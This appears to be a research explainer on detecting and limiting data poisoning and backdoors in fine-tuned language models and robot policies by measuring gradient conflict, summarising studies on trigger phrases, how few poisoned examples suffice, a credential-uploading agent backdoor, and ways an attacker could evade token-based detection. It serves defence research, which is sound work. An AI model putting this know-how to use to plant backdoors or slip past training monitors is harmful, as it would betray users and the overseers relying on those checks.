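# Detecting and suppressing poisoned fine-tuning with gradient conflict

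## Poisoned fine-tuning and what a gradient can show

Fine-tuning continues training an existing neural network on a smaller dataset, so that a general model gets good at one job, such as sorting a company's support tickets or moving a particular robot arm. The data often comes from people other than those running the training, such as customers who upload it, contractors who produce it, or volunteers who share it online. An attacker poisons the data by adding examples that teach the model behaviour the attacker wants.

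Some recent defences use techniques from multi-task learning, which trains one model on several objectives at once. These objectives can push the model's parameters in opposite directions, so researchers in that field built methods to measure this conflict and alter the training step when it occurs. A defender can use the same methods to check whether untrusted data is pushing a model away from behaviour worth keeping.

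### Three situations

Suppose a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads 1,000 rows. Most are film-review sentences with sentiment labels, but 50 are harmful questions with compliant answers, such as a request for a computer virus followed by instructions. Training on this data is called harmful fine-tuning, and it weakens a model's refusals in general. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this case on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. After ordinary training, a safety classifier marked 34.9% of the model's answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, a percentage known as the harmful score. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at about 94% for every share of harmful data they tested, so a provider who checked only that task would not have noticed the problem.

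The attacker controls only some rows of the uploaded data. *Antibody* (2026) also includes users in this role who upload harmful data by accident. The provider runs the whole training loop and hosts the resulting model. *Surgery* (2026) assumes that the provider also keeps two trusted datasets from public sources, one pairing harmful prompts with refusals and the other pairing them with harmful answers. Yi and colleagues use only 100 safety examples.

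A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a working backdoor, this rate approaches 100%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays the same (about 88% in this case).

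The attacker chooses the trigger and writes some of the examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that the defender holds the dataset and runs the training but normally knows neither the trigger nor which examples carry it. They add that a defender's trusted data can fail, or even backfire, when it covers a different harm from the one the attacker intends. For example, a hundred refusals of bomb-making questions have no obvious bearing on an attack that teaches the model to name the wrong capitals.

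The third case is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to actions and learns from recorded demonstrations. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) added three poisoned recordings to 320 recordings of an arm placing a Lego brick on a square. The poisoned recordings had the word "!Imperio" before the instruction and one fixed joint position in place of every action. The fine-tuned policy still placed the brick in about half of the trials on normal instructions, but never did so when the instruction included the trigger. The unpoisoned policy's success rate also fell, to 27.8%, when the trigger word was added, so the poison does not account for the whole drop. An attacker in this setting contributes recordings to a shared dataset. The defender picks the datasets, runs the training, and can record trusted demonstrations, though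 this takes an operator's time.

*AttackVLA* (2025) defines the poison rate as m/(n+m), where n is the number of clean demonstrations and m is the number of poisoned ones. For the Lego arm, the rate is 3/323, a little under 1%.

### How few examples are enough

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recounts an earlier result in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, repeated over five passes, compromised the safety training of one of OpenAI's GPT models at a cost of less than $0.20. That result did not establish whether a larger clean dataset would have protected the model.

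The best evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more comes from a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless they were accompanied by a trigger of three Latin words. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share.

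They found the same on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. One backdoor there made the model switch from English to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all, it passed 80% success at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The curve they fitted to these runs is

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is now the size of the whole dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Each added example shrinks the exponent by a tenth and so pushes the rate towards 1. On this curve, a hundredfold larger dataset raises the β needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Other formulas would fit the same runs, as Souly and colleagues concede, so the weak dependence on n deserves more trust than the exact form.

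The number of poisoned examples needed does change with choices the defender usually makes. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) sixteenfold reduced the number needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20. In the Llama runs, poison followed by clean data mostly failed. In pretraining, the far larger first stage of training, 250 poisoned documents made models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters print gibberish in response to a trigger, but 100 did not.

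Anthropic cautioned in its summary that the main result concerns simple, low-stakes behaviours, and later work suggests that the caution was right. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught a tool-using agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, which they defined as 90% attack success. With 750, the backdoor failed to install even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Successful installation became common from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was more than ten times higher. Near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same training loss but with attack success rates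 from 23% to 99.7%, so the loss curve may be a poor way to detect poisoning.

Other complex behaviours also look hard to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger fired on at most 1.4% of prompts at poison rates of 0.01% or lower, though each setting was run only once. Huang, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) that older attacks meant to make a robot carry out a whole substitute task succeeded on average only about 8 to 18% of the time at a 1% poison rate.

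I would not infer a safe threshold from any of this. A defender has to expect anywhere from a few dozen to about a thousand bad examples, possibly in a very large dataset.

### Loss, gradient and angle

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the target on an example. The gradient contains one slope per parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss.

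For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, and give each request a compliance score s = a·h + b·t, where h is 1 if the request is harmful, t is 1 if the trigger is present, and both are otherwise 0. The target y is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, and the loss is ½(s − y)². The gradient with respect to (a, b) is then (s − y)·(h, t). The parameters start at a = 0.5 and b = 0.

| Training example | (h, t) | Target | Gradient | Cosine similarity with the trusted gradient |
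|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted: harmful request, refusal | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Harmful request, compliance | (1, 0) | 1 | (−0.5, 0) | −1 |
| Harmful request with trigger, compliance | (1, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.71 |

The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the trusted and the triggered example, it is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.5) = −0.25. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients, 0.5 and 0.71, gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. The trusted gradient is the reference gradient, which the defender computes on trusted data and compares with other gradients. A negative inner product is called a gradient conflict. In this case, one step of size 0.1 on the triggered example moves the parameters to (0.55, 0.05) and raises the loss on the trusted example from 0.125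 to 0.151.

In practice, training usually averages the gradients of a small random group of examples, called a minibatch, and steps against the average. If a minibatch contains only the trusted and the triggered example, the average is (0, −0.25). The two gradients cancel on a, so the step changes only b, the weight of the trigger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, observed something similar in full-sized models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They suggest that the clean lists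 allow training to tie the German to the name, because the data now also includes the task without the name. Some minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. The Llama experiments of Souly and colleagues also included one untriggered refusal for every poisoned example, and this contrast may have helped the attack.

A real model has billions of parameters, and many fine-tuning runs change almost none of them. A LoRA adapter is a small set of low-rank weights added to the model and trained while the original weights stay frozen. The adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. At rank 8, which Yi and colleagues used, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. A defender in such a run compares gradients over the adapter's weights only, which saves a good deal of memory.

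### The hypothesis, and three uses for it

The hypothesis is that a malicious objective produces gradients that conflict with those of a trusted one, so a defender can detect poisoning by monitoring for that conflict. As expected, Yi and colleagues found that in harmful fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the user's data and the safety data fell steadily from 0.02 with no harmful examples to −0.16 when every example was harmful. But even at −0.16 the gradients are nearly perpendicular, and the lowest non-zero harmful share they list is 25%, although a 5% share had already produced a harmful score of 34.9%. *ATAAT* (2026), a paper on backdoors in robot policies, treats gradient conflict as the obstacle an attack has to overcome.

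The two-parameter model gives a reason to doubt that gradient conflict can reveal backdoors. At a = 0 and b = 1, the model refuses every harmful request without the trigger and complies with every one that has it. Both losses and both gradients are zero there, so the conflict present at the start of training has disappeared by the time the model reaches this solution.

How much this matters depends on the defender's goal. One goal is to flag poisoned runs, which requires a summary of each whole run and some clean runs for comparison. A false alarm delays an honest customer. Sparse poison is hard to detect this way. The German-switching runs on GPT-3.5-Turbo used one example per update and had 90 poisoned examples in 100,000, so fewer than one update in a thousand contained poison, and an average over the run would barely change.

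Finding the bad examples is a different task. Providers need to do it because, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes, a provider who discovers the damage afterwards may not know which examples caused it. The task requires a separate gradient for each example, which ordinary training does not keep because it averages gradients within the minibatch. The result of Clarke and colleagues adds another difficulty. The same example can be nearly harmless in one dataset and plant a backdoor in another, so judging each example in isolation will miss how its effect depends on the rest of the dataset.

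The remaining job is to change the updates so that the model does not learn the harmful behaviour. The defender does not have to identify the poisoned rows or decide whether the run was poisoned. The measures of success are the harmful score or the attack success rate after training, and accuracy on the customer's task. SafeGrad, for example, alters the updates and leaves every poisoned row in the dataset.

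## Measuring conflict between two objectives

Before a model takes a training step on a suspicious batch of data, a defender can use calculus to estimate how that step will affect behaviour the defender already trusts.

### From a small step to an inner product

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, g for the gradient of the untrusted batch, η for the step size, and r for the reference gradient, which is the gradient of the trusted loss L. Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. A Taylor expansion gives the trusted loss at the new point:

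L(θ − ηg) = L(θ) − η⟨g, r⟩ + ½η²gᵀHg + …

Here ⟨g, r⟩ is the inner product, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the slopes change as the parameters move. When η is small, the η² term is much smaller than the one before it, so the trusted loss changes by about −η⟨g, r⟩ and goes up if the inner product is negative.

The two-parameter model from the previous section shows how good the approximation is. The gradients of the triggered and trusted examples had an inner product of −0.25, so a step of 0.1 on the triggered example should raise the trusted loss by 0.025. The actual rise is 0.02625, and the second-order term accounts for the other 0.00125.

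Cosine similarity has the same sign as the inner product but leaves out the lengths of the gradients. That makes it easier to compare across steps and runs, since gradients usually shrink as a model learns. But it doesn't measure how much damage a step does, because a large gradient with a cosine of −0.05 may change the trusted loss much more than a tiny one with a cosine of −1. A defender who logs the two lengths along with the cosine can recover the inner product later.

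The approximation is weakest when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, which is the usual case in large models. Suppose the cosine is a small positive number c, and the trusted loss has curvature κ along the direction of g. The first-order term then predicts that this loss will fall, but the second-order term outweighs it whenever ηκ|g| is greater than 2c|r|. This happens most easily when |r| is small, as it is when the model already does well on the trusted data.

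In the two-parameter model, setting a and b to 0 gives a model that refuses everything. The trusted gradient is then zero, so the cosine is undefined. One step of 0.1 on the triggered example still moves the parameters to (0.1, 0.1) and raises the trusted loss from 0 to 0.005. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* gives a general bound for this effect. A step perpendicular to the safety gradient can raise the safety loss by up to ½Kη²|g|², where K is the largest curvature of that loss. These small rises can add up over the many steps of a training run.

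### What the optimiser does to the gradient

Most fine-tuning runs use Adam or its variant AdamW rather than ordinary gradient descent. These optimizers keep a running average of past gradients (momentum) and divide each entry by an estimate of that entry's typical size. The update can therefore point in quite a different direction from g.

*Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) studies this mismatch in networks that solve physics equations. It starts with a method that combines several gradients into one direction that conflicts with none of them. After Adam processes that direction, the result can conflict with some of the gradients again. One cause is momentum, Adam's running average of past gradients. By default, each new average is 90% the previous average and 10% the new gradient, so an old direction can persist for several steps after the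 data changes.

Adam's division by typical size can reverse the sign of the test even without momentum. For example, if the reference gradient is (1, 3) and the untrusted gradient is (4, −1), their inner product is 4 − 3 = 1, so the plain test predicts that the trusted loss will fall. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, which turns (4, −1) into (1, −1). The inner product with the reference is now 1 − 3 = −2, and the trusted loss rises. *MAdam* (2026) derives the general form, an inner product with each parameter weighted by Adam's scaling, and demonstrates the reversal on a synthetic two-task problem.

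Hattler and colleagues reduced this mismatch in the physics networks by setting to zero every entry of Adam's step whose sign disagreed with the conflict-free direction, then enlarging the rest to compensate. On three equations, this reduced the error by 19 to 28% compared with leaving Adam's step unchanged. There is no equivalent figure here for language models, though they use the same optimiser.

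Gradient clipping matters less. The common version scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, which reduces the predicted change in loss but leaves the cosine the same. Clipping each entry separately does change the direction. AdamW's weight decay pulls the weights towards zero regardless of the current data.

A defender can account for all of this by recording the parameters before and after a step and taking the inner product of the change with r. This predicts the damage better than the raw gradient does, but it is worse for finding which batch caused it. The raw gradient comes from a single batch, whereas momentum means that a batch from ten steps ago still has about a third of its original weight in the current step. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW but computed their cosines on the gradients, so their figures describe the gradients from the data rather than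 the steps the model took.

### Choosing the trusted loss

Refusals of harmful requests are the usual reference for language models, partly because a defender needs few of them. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* uses a single exchange in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant declines. To justify using one example, the paper splits the safety gradient of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into its main directions. The directions from one example overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch, on a scale where 1 means one set contains the other. This supports using one example to find the relevant set of directions more than it supports trusting the cosine from one example, because two gradients can share a set of directions and still point different ways within it.

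A refusal loss also measures only one side of the behaviour. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that weakens refusals with harmless data, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The attack's average gradient had a cosine of 0.158 with the gradient for answering harmful questions and −0.135 with the gradient for refusing them. For an ordinary fine-tuning version of the attack, the cosines were 0.072 and 0.009. A defender using only the refusal gradient would have seen almost no signal from the fine-tuning version, although its gradient leaned slightly towards answering. Using both gradients catches more, but requires the defender to keep a set of harmful answers.

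Neither reference is much use for many backdoors, such as the one that made a model agree with a wrong guess about the capital of Peru. Trusted examples of the customer's own task are a better reference for these, such as conversations in which the assistant corrects a mistaken user or, for a robot, demonstrations that the defender recorded. But most of the untrusted data teaches the same task, so its gradient should already agree with the reference. A few poisoned rows might only lower the cosine from 0.5 to 0.45, and a test for negative values would miss them.

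Yi and colleagues prefer a third option, comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself from before fine-tuning. On each safety prompt, they measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The frozen model gives a target probability for every possible next token, so it makes better use of scarce data than a refusal example, which rewards only the particular words it contains. With ten trusted examples, the harmful score under their defence was 4.6% using the frozen model and 31.5% using refusals.

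As a detector, though, the frozen-model loss can flag harmless data because of how it is defined. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. After a first step of −ηg, the reference gradient is approximately −ηFg, where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the model's output probabilities. If the next batch has a similar gradient, its inner product with the reference gradient is about −ηgᵀFg, which can never be positive. Any data that keeps pushing the model's answers to the safety prompts in one direction will therefore appear to conflict, even if the data is harmless and the answers are still refusals. This makes the loss much better suited to keeping the model's behaviour fixed than to detecting poison.

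### Which weights, which examples and which words

An inner product over the whole model is the sum of the inner products over its parts, so a strong conflict in one layer can disappear from the total if the objectives agree in other layers. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found that conflict between two training objectives varied widely between modules, the separate attention, feed-forward and normalisation blocks that make up a language model. They therefore test each module separately.

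Testing each module separately creates many more chances for a false alarm. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven large weight matrices each, which makes 224 tests at every step. If cosines on clean data scatter evenly around zero, about half of them will be negative. A defender would need to look for modules whose cosines stay negative over many steps or are far more negative than in clean runs.

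Measuring conflict in only a few modules saves memory. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses only the final attention projection layer, and even that gives more than 26 million numbers per example. The choice of module could matter. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the weakening of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data mainly to the last layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the curvature of the safety loss in the final feed-forward output matrix rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question task. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. These experiments measured curvature and activations, so they suggest where to look for conflict but don't establish that it appears there.

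Measuring only the adapter in a LoRA run leaves out conflict in the frozen weights, but training cannot act on that conflict. The adapter's product BA normally starts with B at zero and A random. On the first step, A's gradient is therefore zero, and B's gradient is the full gradient multiplied by the random A. Cosines from the first few steps depend partly on A's random values, so a defender comparing runs should start them from the same adapter.

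The next choice is how many examples to average the gradient over. Per-example gradients give the most detail, and later sections discuss filters that use them. The batch gradient takes little extra computation because training needs it anyway. Averaging over several batches gives a steadier estimate. *GCond* (Limarenko, Studenikina and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models, accumulating gradients before resolving any conflict between tasks.

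Finally, the defender chooses which tokens (words or parts of words) in the response to include in the measurement. The DPO study used only the first ten. Refusals usually begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the rest of the response tends to continue in the same way. Guo and colleagues found evidence for this when they forced one damaged Llama model to begin its answers with a refusal phrase. Its attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% with no change to its weights. The opening words make up a small part of the average loss over a long answer, so measuring them alone should give a clearer signal about refusals.

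The same choice gives an attacker a way to avoid detection. A poisoned answer could open with a polite refusal and then supply the instructions anyway. A tool-using agent could behave normally for several sentences before it uploads the user's credentials. A defender who does not know the attacker's goal therefore has a reason to compute both versions, which takes a second backward pass but no new data.

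### The labelling problem

Published comparisons of clean and poisoned gradients usually start with two datasets that the researchers have already separated. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, for example, computes gradients for 400 examples of insecure code and 400 from a version with an educational framing, then compares every pair. This can show that the two kinds of data pull a model in different directions. But a defender has a single dataset and doesn't know which rows are poisoned, so they would have to find those rows before they could compute a separate gradient for them, and finding them is what the gradient was meant to help with.

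Some of the processing also depends on the labels, though less obviously. The same paper subtracts the average from each column of its table of cosines, which makes the differences between the groups easier to see. That average falls midway between the groups when they are the same size, but it would fall almost exactly on the clean group's average in a dataset with 1% poison.

The defender can observe only a mixture, like the user datasets whose cosines Yi and colleagues measured. The middle column below gives their result at each harmful share, and the last column gives a simple calculation for comparison.

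| Harmful share of the data | Measured cosine | Straight-line mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| 50% | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| 75% | −0.13 | −0.115 |
| 100% | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The calculation assumes that every gradient has a length of 1, that clean examples have a cosine of 0.02 with the reference, and that poisoned ones have a cosine of −0.16. If a share p of the data is poisoned, the inner product of the average gradient with a reference of length 1 is

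(1 − p) × 0.02 + p × (−0.16) = 0.02 − 0.18p.

This average turns negative only when p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. Yi and colleagues trained in batches of ten, so a batch with one poisoned row would average +0.002, and one with two would average −0.016.

If 5% of the dataset is poisoned, a share that was enough to seriously damage the undefended model, about 60% of batches of ten would contain no poisoned rows and about 32% would contain exactly one. Only about 9% would contain two or more, so about 86 steps in a run of 1,000 would show a conflict. Averaging over many batches would hide even those conflicts, because the average settles at +0.011.

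These figures are illustrative, and real gradients differ in length. If a poisoned gradient is k times as long as a clean one, the inner product turns negative at a poisoned share of 1/(1 + 8k). This threshold falls to 4% if poisoned gradients are three times as long as clean ones, and rises to 27% if they are a third as long. A model that reliably refuses assigns a very low probability to a compliant answer, so poisoned gradients are probably long at the beginning of training and shorter once the model has learned from them. The measured cosine at a 25% share was twice as negative as the straight line predicts, which would fit with longer poisoned gradients. Part of the gap, however, arises because averaging gradients that point in different directions makes the result shorter, and dividing by that shorter length makes the cosine larger in magnitude.

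Sparse poison may therefore be easiest to detect in the early steps. A refusal reference is available then, though it is weak, while the frozen-model reference starts at zero.

### How much noise to expect

Whether a cosine of −0.05 is small depends on how much cosines vary by chance. For random directions in a space with many dimensions, the variation is tiny. If the reference direction lies along the first axis of a d-dimensional space, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so the average square is 1/d and the cosine's typical size is 1/√d.

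For an adapter with 65,536 trainable parameters, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/256, or about 0.004. A cosine similarity of −0.05 would then be almost 13 standard deviations below zero, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. In practice, this calculation badly understates the noise, because the gradients of real examples concentrate in a few directions.

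Guo and colleagues measured the bunching by examining how gradients varied over 100 examples of each kind. In their starting model, before any extra safety training, the strongest direction in each block accounted for 49% of the variation for refusals and 27% for science questions. The top five directions accounted for 52% of the variation for science questions. The true concentration is probably lower, because a sample of 100 examples can reveal at most 100 directions. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found a similar pattern by another method. In Llama, the ten largest components of each gradient matrix held 85% of the gradient's squared size for safety, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code.

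If the noise in a batch were spread evenly across only 100 directions, and the reference lay within their span, the typical cosine from chance alone would be 1/√100, or 0.1, so a reading of −0.05 would be unremarkable. If the reference lay outside that span, the noise would hardly affect the cosine. A defender can therefore learn very little about the right threshold from the number of parameters.

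Noise in small batches also lengthens the measured gradient, which pulls the average cosine towards zero. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the gradients of individual examples typically lie a distance of 5 from it. In a batch of ten, the noise has a length of 5/√10, or 1.58, and the measured gradient has a length of about 1.87. A true cosine of −0.16 then shrinks to −0.086 on average, and a true cosine of 0.02 shrinks to 0.011. With the noise spread over 100 directions as before, individual readings scatter around these averages by about 0.085. Roughly 45% of honest batches would have a negative cosine, and about 16% of wholly harmful ones would have a positive one.

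These numbers are invented, but the same calculations work with measured ones. A defender can hold the parameters fixed, draw repeated batches from trusted data, compute the cosine for each, and measure how much the cosines vary. Longer averages reduce this variation, but they also dilute sparse poison with clean data.

### How often honest objectives conflict

Two legitimate objectives can conflict even when the measurement is noise-free. The alarm threshold has to allow for this conflict, but the evidence on how much to allow is mixed.

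*PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found little conflict in language model pretraining. The paper describes training a 1-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six kinds of source, such as books, news and forums. The cosine between gradients seldom fell below −0.1 for different languages and was mostly positive for different English sources. Similarity started high and declined during training, and gradients were more similar for related languages, such as English and German, than for distant ones. A multi-task method that alters only conflicting gradients performed much like plain mixing, which is consistent with conflict being rare.

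Although cosines in pretraining are seldom below −0.1, that value would be a poor threshold for a fine-tuning service. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.09 for a dataset in which half of the examples were harmful, so a provider using that threshold would accept the dataset.

The settings also differ in ways that favour agreement in pretraining. The *PiKE* models were trained from scratch, and a model that hasn't yet learned grammar can improve on every kind of text at once. Their batches contained 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which averages out far more noise than a batch of ten short reviews.

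Cai and colleagues found the opposite in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics, with a reward for correct answers, and on general chat, with a separate model's ratings as the reward. The two gradients conflicted frequently throughout training, partly because maths training made the models' word choices more predictable while chat training made them more varied, so each objective tended to undo part of the other's effect.

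When Cai and colleagues removed the opposing components module by module, the Qwen model's average score across all their benchmarks rose from 40.4 to 44.9, so this conflict was more than noise. Neither dataset was poisoned, so a detector that treated every negative cosine as evidence of an attack would have raised false alarms through much of an ordinary training run.

In supervised fine-tuning, the case most relevant to a fine-tuning service, the conflict seems to depend on the task. Yi and colleagues measured 0.02 for benign data, with film-review sentiment as their default task, and say that such data does not conflict. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* tracked the cosine between a safety gradient and the gradients of benign maths and code data. The cosine fluctuated around zero and was often negative, and the paper describes the relationship as mostly negative.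 The two papers used different models and tasks, and the second used one refusal as its reference, while Yi and colleagues used 100 safety examples. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

The alarms on maths and code would also not necessarily be false. Five passes over the maths data raised the Llama model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 7.6%, and five passes over the code data raised it to 28.5%, so the conflict corresponded to a real loss of safety. The warning may be useful to a provider who wants to protect refusals, but one who uses it to identify attackers would accuse an honest programmer.

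The threshold must therefore come from clean runs that resemble the suspect one, with the same model, optimiser, batch size, reference data and type of task. Even a threshold that only 1% of clean steps cross will raise about ten false alarms in a clean run of 1,000 steps, so a cosine that stays low is better evidence of poisoning than a single low value. The cosine plotted by Yi and colleagues stayed negative throughout training when 25% of the data was harmful, while the maths and code cosines repeatedly crossed zero. If that difference holds on other tasks, the proportion of steps below zero could distinguish heavy poisoning from ordinary interference, though it would not help when only 5% of the data is harmful.

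A run that stays above the threshold may still produce an unsafe model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 harmless instruction-following examples whose gradients were least similar to those of known harmful data. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing low-conflict data therefore helped, but the model still complied with most harmful requests. With a second selection method and a model that had received extra safety training, the attack success rate was slightly higher for low-conflict examples (70.6%) than for random ones (63.4%).

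Those runs updated every parameter. With a LoRA adapter and random examples, the same starting model reached only 2.4%, so a provider that trains adapters on small datasets faces a milder problem. The selection used gradients computed before fine-tuning, which then took 25 steps. Conflict could have appeared during those steps, or the second-order term could have caused the harm without any conflict. Measuring the cosine at every step would distinguish these two explanations.

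## What multi-task gradient methods do to a malicious objective

Researchers in multi-task learning have proposed several rules for combining conflicting gradients. These rules are all meant to help every objective succeed, but a defender who uses one may be applying it to a malicious objective that should fail.

Poisoned data becomes a separate objective when the training code computes a gradient for each source of data. A robotics team might compute one gradient for each of ten volunteers who provide demonstrations, one of whom is malicious. A fine-tuning service usually has two sources, its own trusted data and the customer's partly poisoned upload. The simplest case to analyse has one clean source and one that is entirely poisoned.

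Suppose the clean task's gradient is g₁ = (1, 0) and the poison's is g₂ = (−0.5, 0.866). Both have length 1, and their cosine is −0.5, a much stronger conflict than Yi and colleagues measured. For a training step of −ηd, the inner product ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ again measures first-order progress on objective i. Adding the two gradients gives d = (0.5, 0.866) and progress of 0.5 on each objective.

### Correcting both gradients or only one

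Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". If gᵢ and gⱼ have a negative inner product, PCGrad replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ,

which is the part of gᵢ perpendicular to gⱼ. It corrects gⱼ against the original gᵢ in the same way and then adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

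In the example, the clean gradient becomes (0.75, 0.433) and the poison gradient becomes (0, 0.866). Their sum, (0.75, 1.299), gives progress of 0.75 on each objective, so this symmetric projection helps the poison as much as the task. With two conflicting objectives, the progress on objective i is always |gᵢ|² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. This is never negative, whereas a plain sum can make one objective worse while improving the other. A defender wants the poison objective to get worse, and symmetric projection prevents that.

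Asymmetric projection corrects only the poison gradient. The update is then (1, 0.866), with progress of 1 on the task and 0.25 on the poison, so the model still learns the poison, but more slowly. Correcting only the clean gradient would reverse those figures, so the defender has to know which source to trust but doesn't need to know which rows are bad. SafeGrad uses the asymmetric form. The idea is older than PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues contrast with earlier work in continual learning. In that work, a model learns tasks in sequence, and only the new task's gradient is corrected, to protect the old tasks.

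Both forms turn out to be weighted sums whose weights change at every step. When the gradients conflict, the updates are

symmetric: (1 + |cos φ|·|g₂|/|g₁|) g₁ + (1 + |cos φ|·|g₁|/|g₂|) g₂

asymmetric: (1 + |cos φ|·|g₂|/|g₁|) g₁ + g₂

The first comes from the convergence analysis of Yu and colleagues, and the second follows from the same algebra. In the example, the symmetric weights are both 1.5, so PCGrad's step is in the same direction as the plain sum but 50% longer. A higher learning rate would do the same, and Adam's rescaling would cancel much of the difference. The asymmetric weights are 1.5 and 1, which changes the direction.

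Symmetric projection also changes the direction of the update when the gradients differ in length, turning it towards the shorter one. Suppose the poison gradient is a tenth as long as the clean one, at (−0.05, 0.087), which could happen if the training code weights each source by its size and the attacker contributed little data. With the plain sum, progress on the poison is −0.04, so training on the clean task makes the model worse at the poisoned behaviour. PCGrad gives the clean gradient a weight of 1.05 and the poison gradient a weight of 6, which raises progress on the poison to +0.0075, so the model learns the poisoned behaviour.

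Asymmetric projection has a smaller effect at realistic angles. At a cosine of −0.16, the most negative value that Yi and colleagues measured, a plain sum of two gradients of length 1 makes progress of 0.84 on each objective. On a single step, correcting the poison gradient raises progress on the trusted objective to 1 but lowers progress on the poison only to 0.81, so it protects the trusted behaviour much more than it holds back the poison.

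### From one step to a whole run

Training the two-parameter model from the first section on its trusted and triggered examples shows how these differences build up. The compliance score starts at 0.5 for both, and the step size is 0.1.

| Update | Score with trigger after 10 steps | Score without trigger after 10 steps | Steps until the score with trigger reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.75 | 0.39 | 34 |
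| Symmetric projection | 0.83 | 0.30 | 16 |
| Asymmetric projection | 0.63 | 0.17 | 29 |

All three runs end with a complete backdoor, at a = 0 and b = 1. Symmetric projection reaches it fastest, partly because its steps are longer. Asymmetric projection slows the backdoor at first but later overtakes the plain sum. Under the plain sum, the two examples pull the weight a in opposite directions, which slows learning on both. Asymmetric projection removes the poisoned example's opposing pull, so the refusal example lowers a quickly, and the poisoned example's loss can then fall only if b, the trigger's weight, increases.

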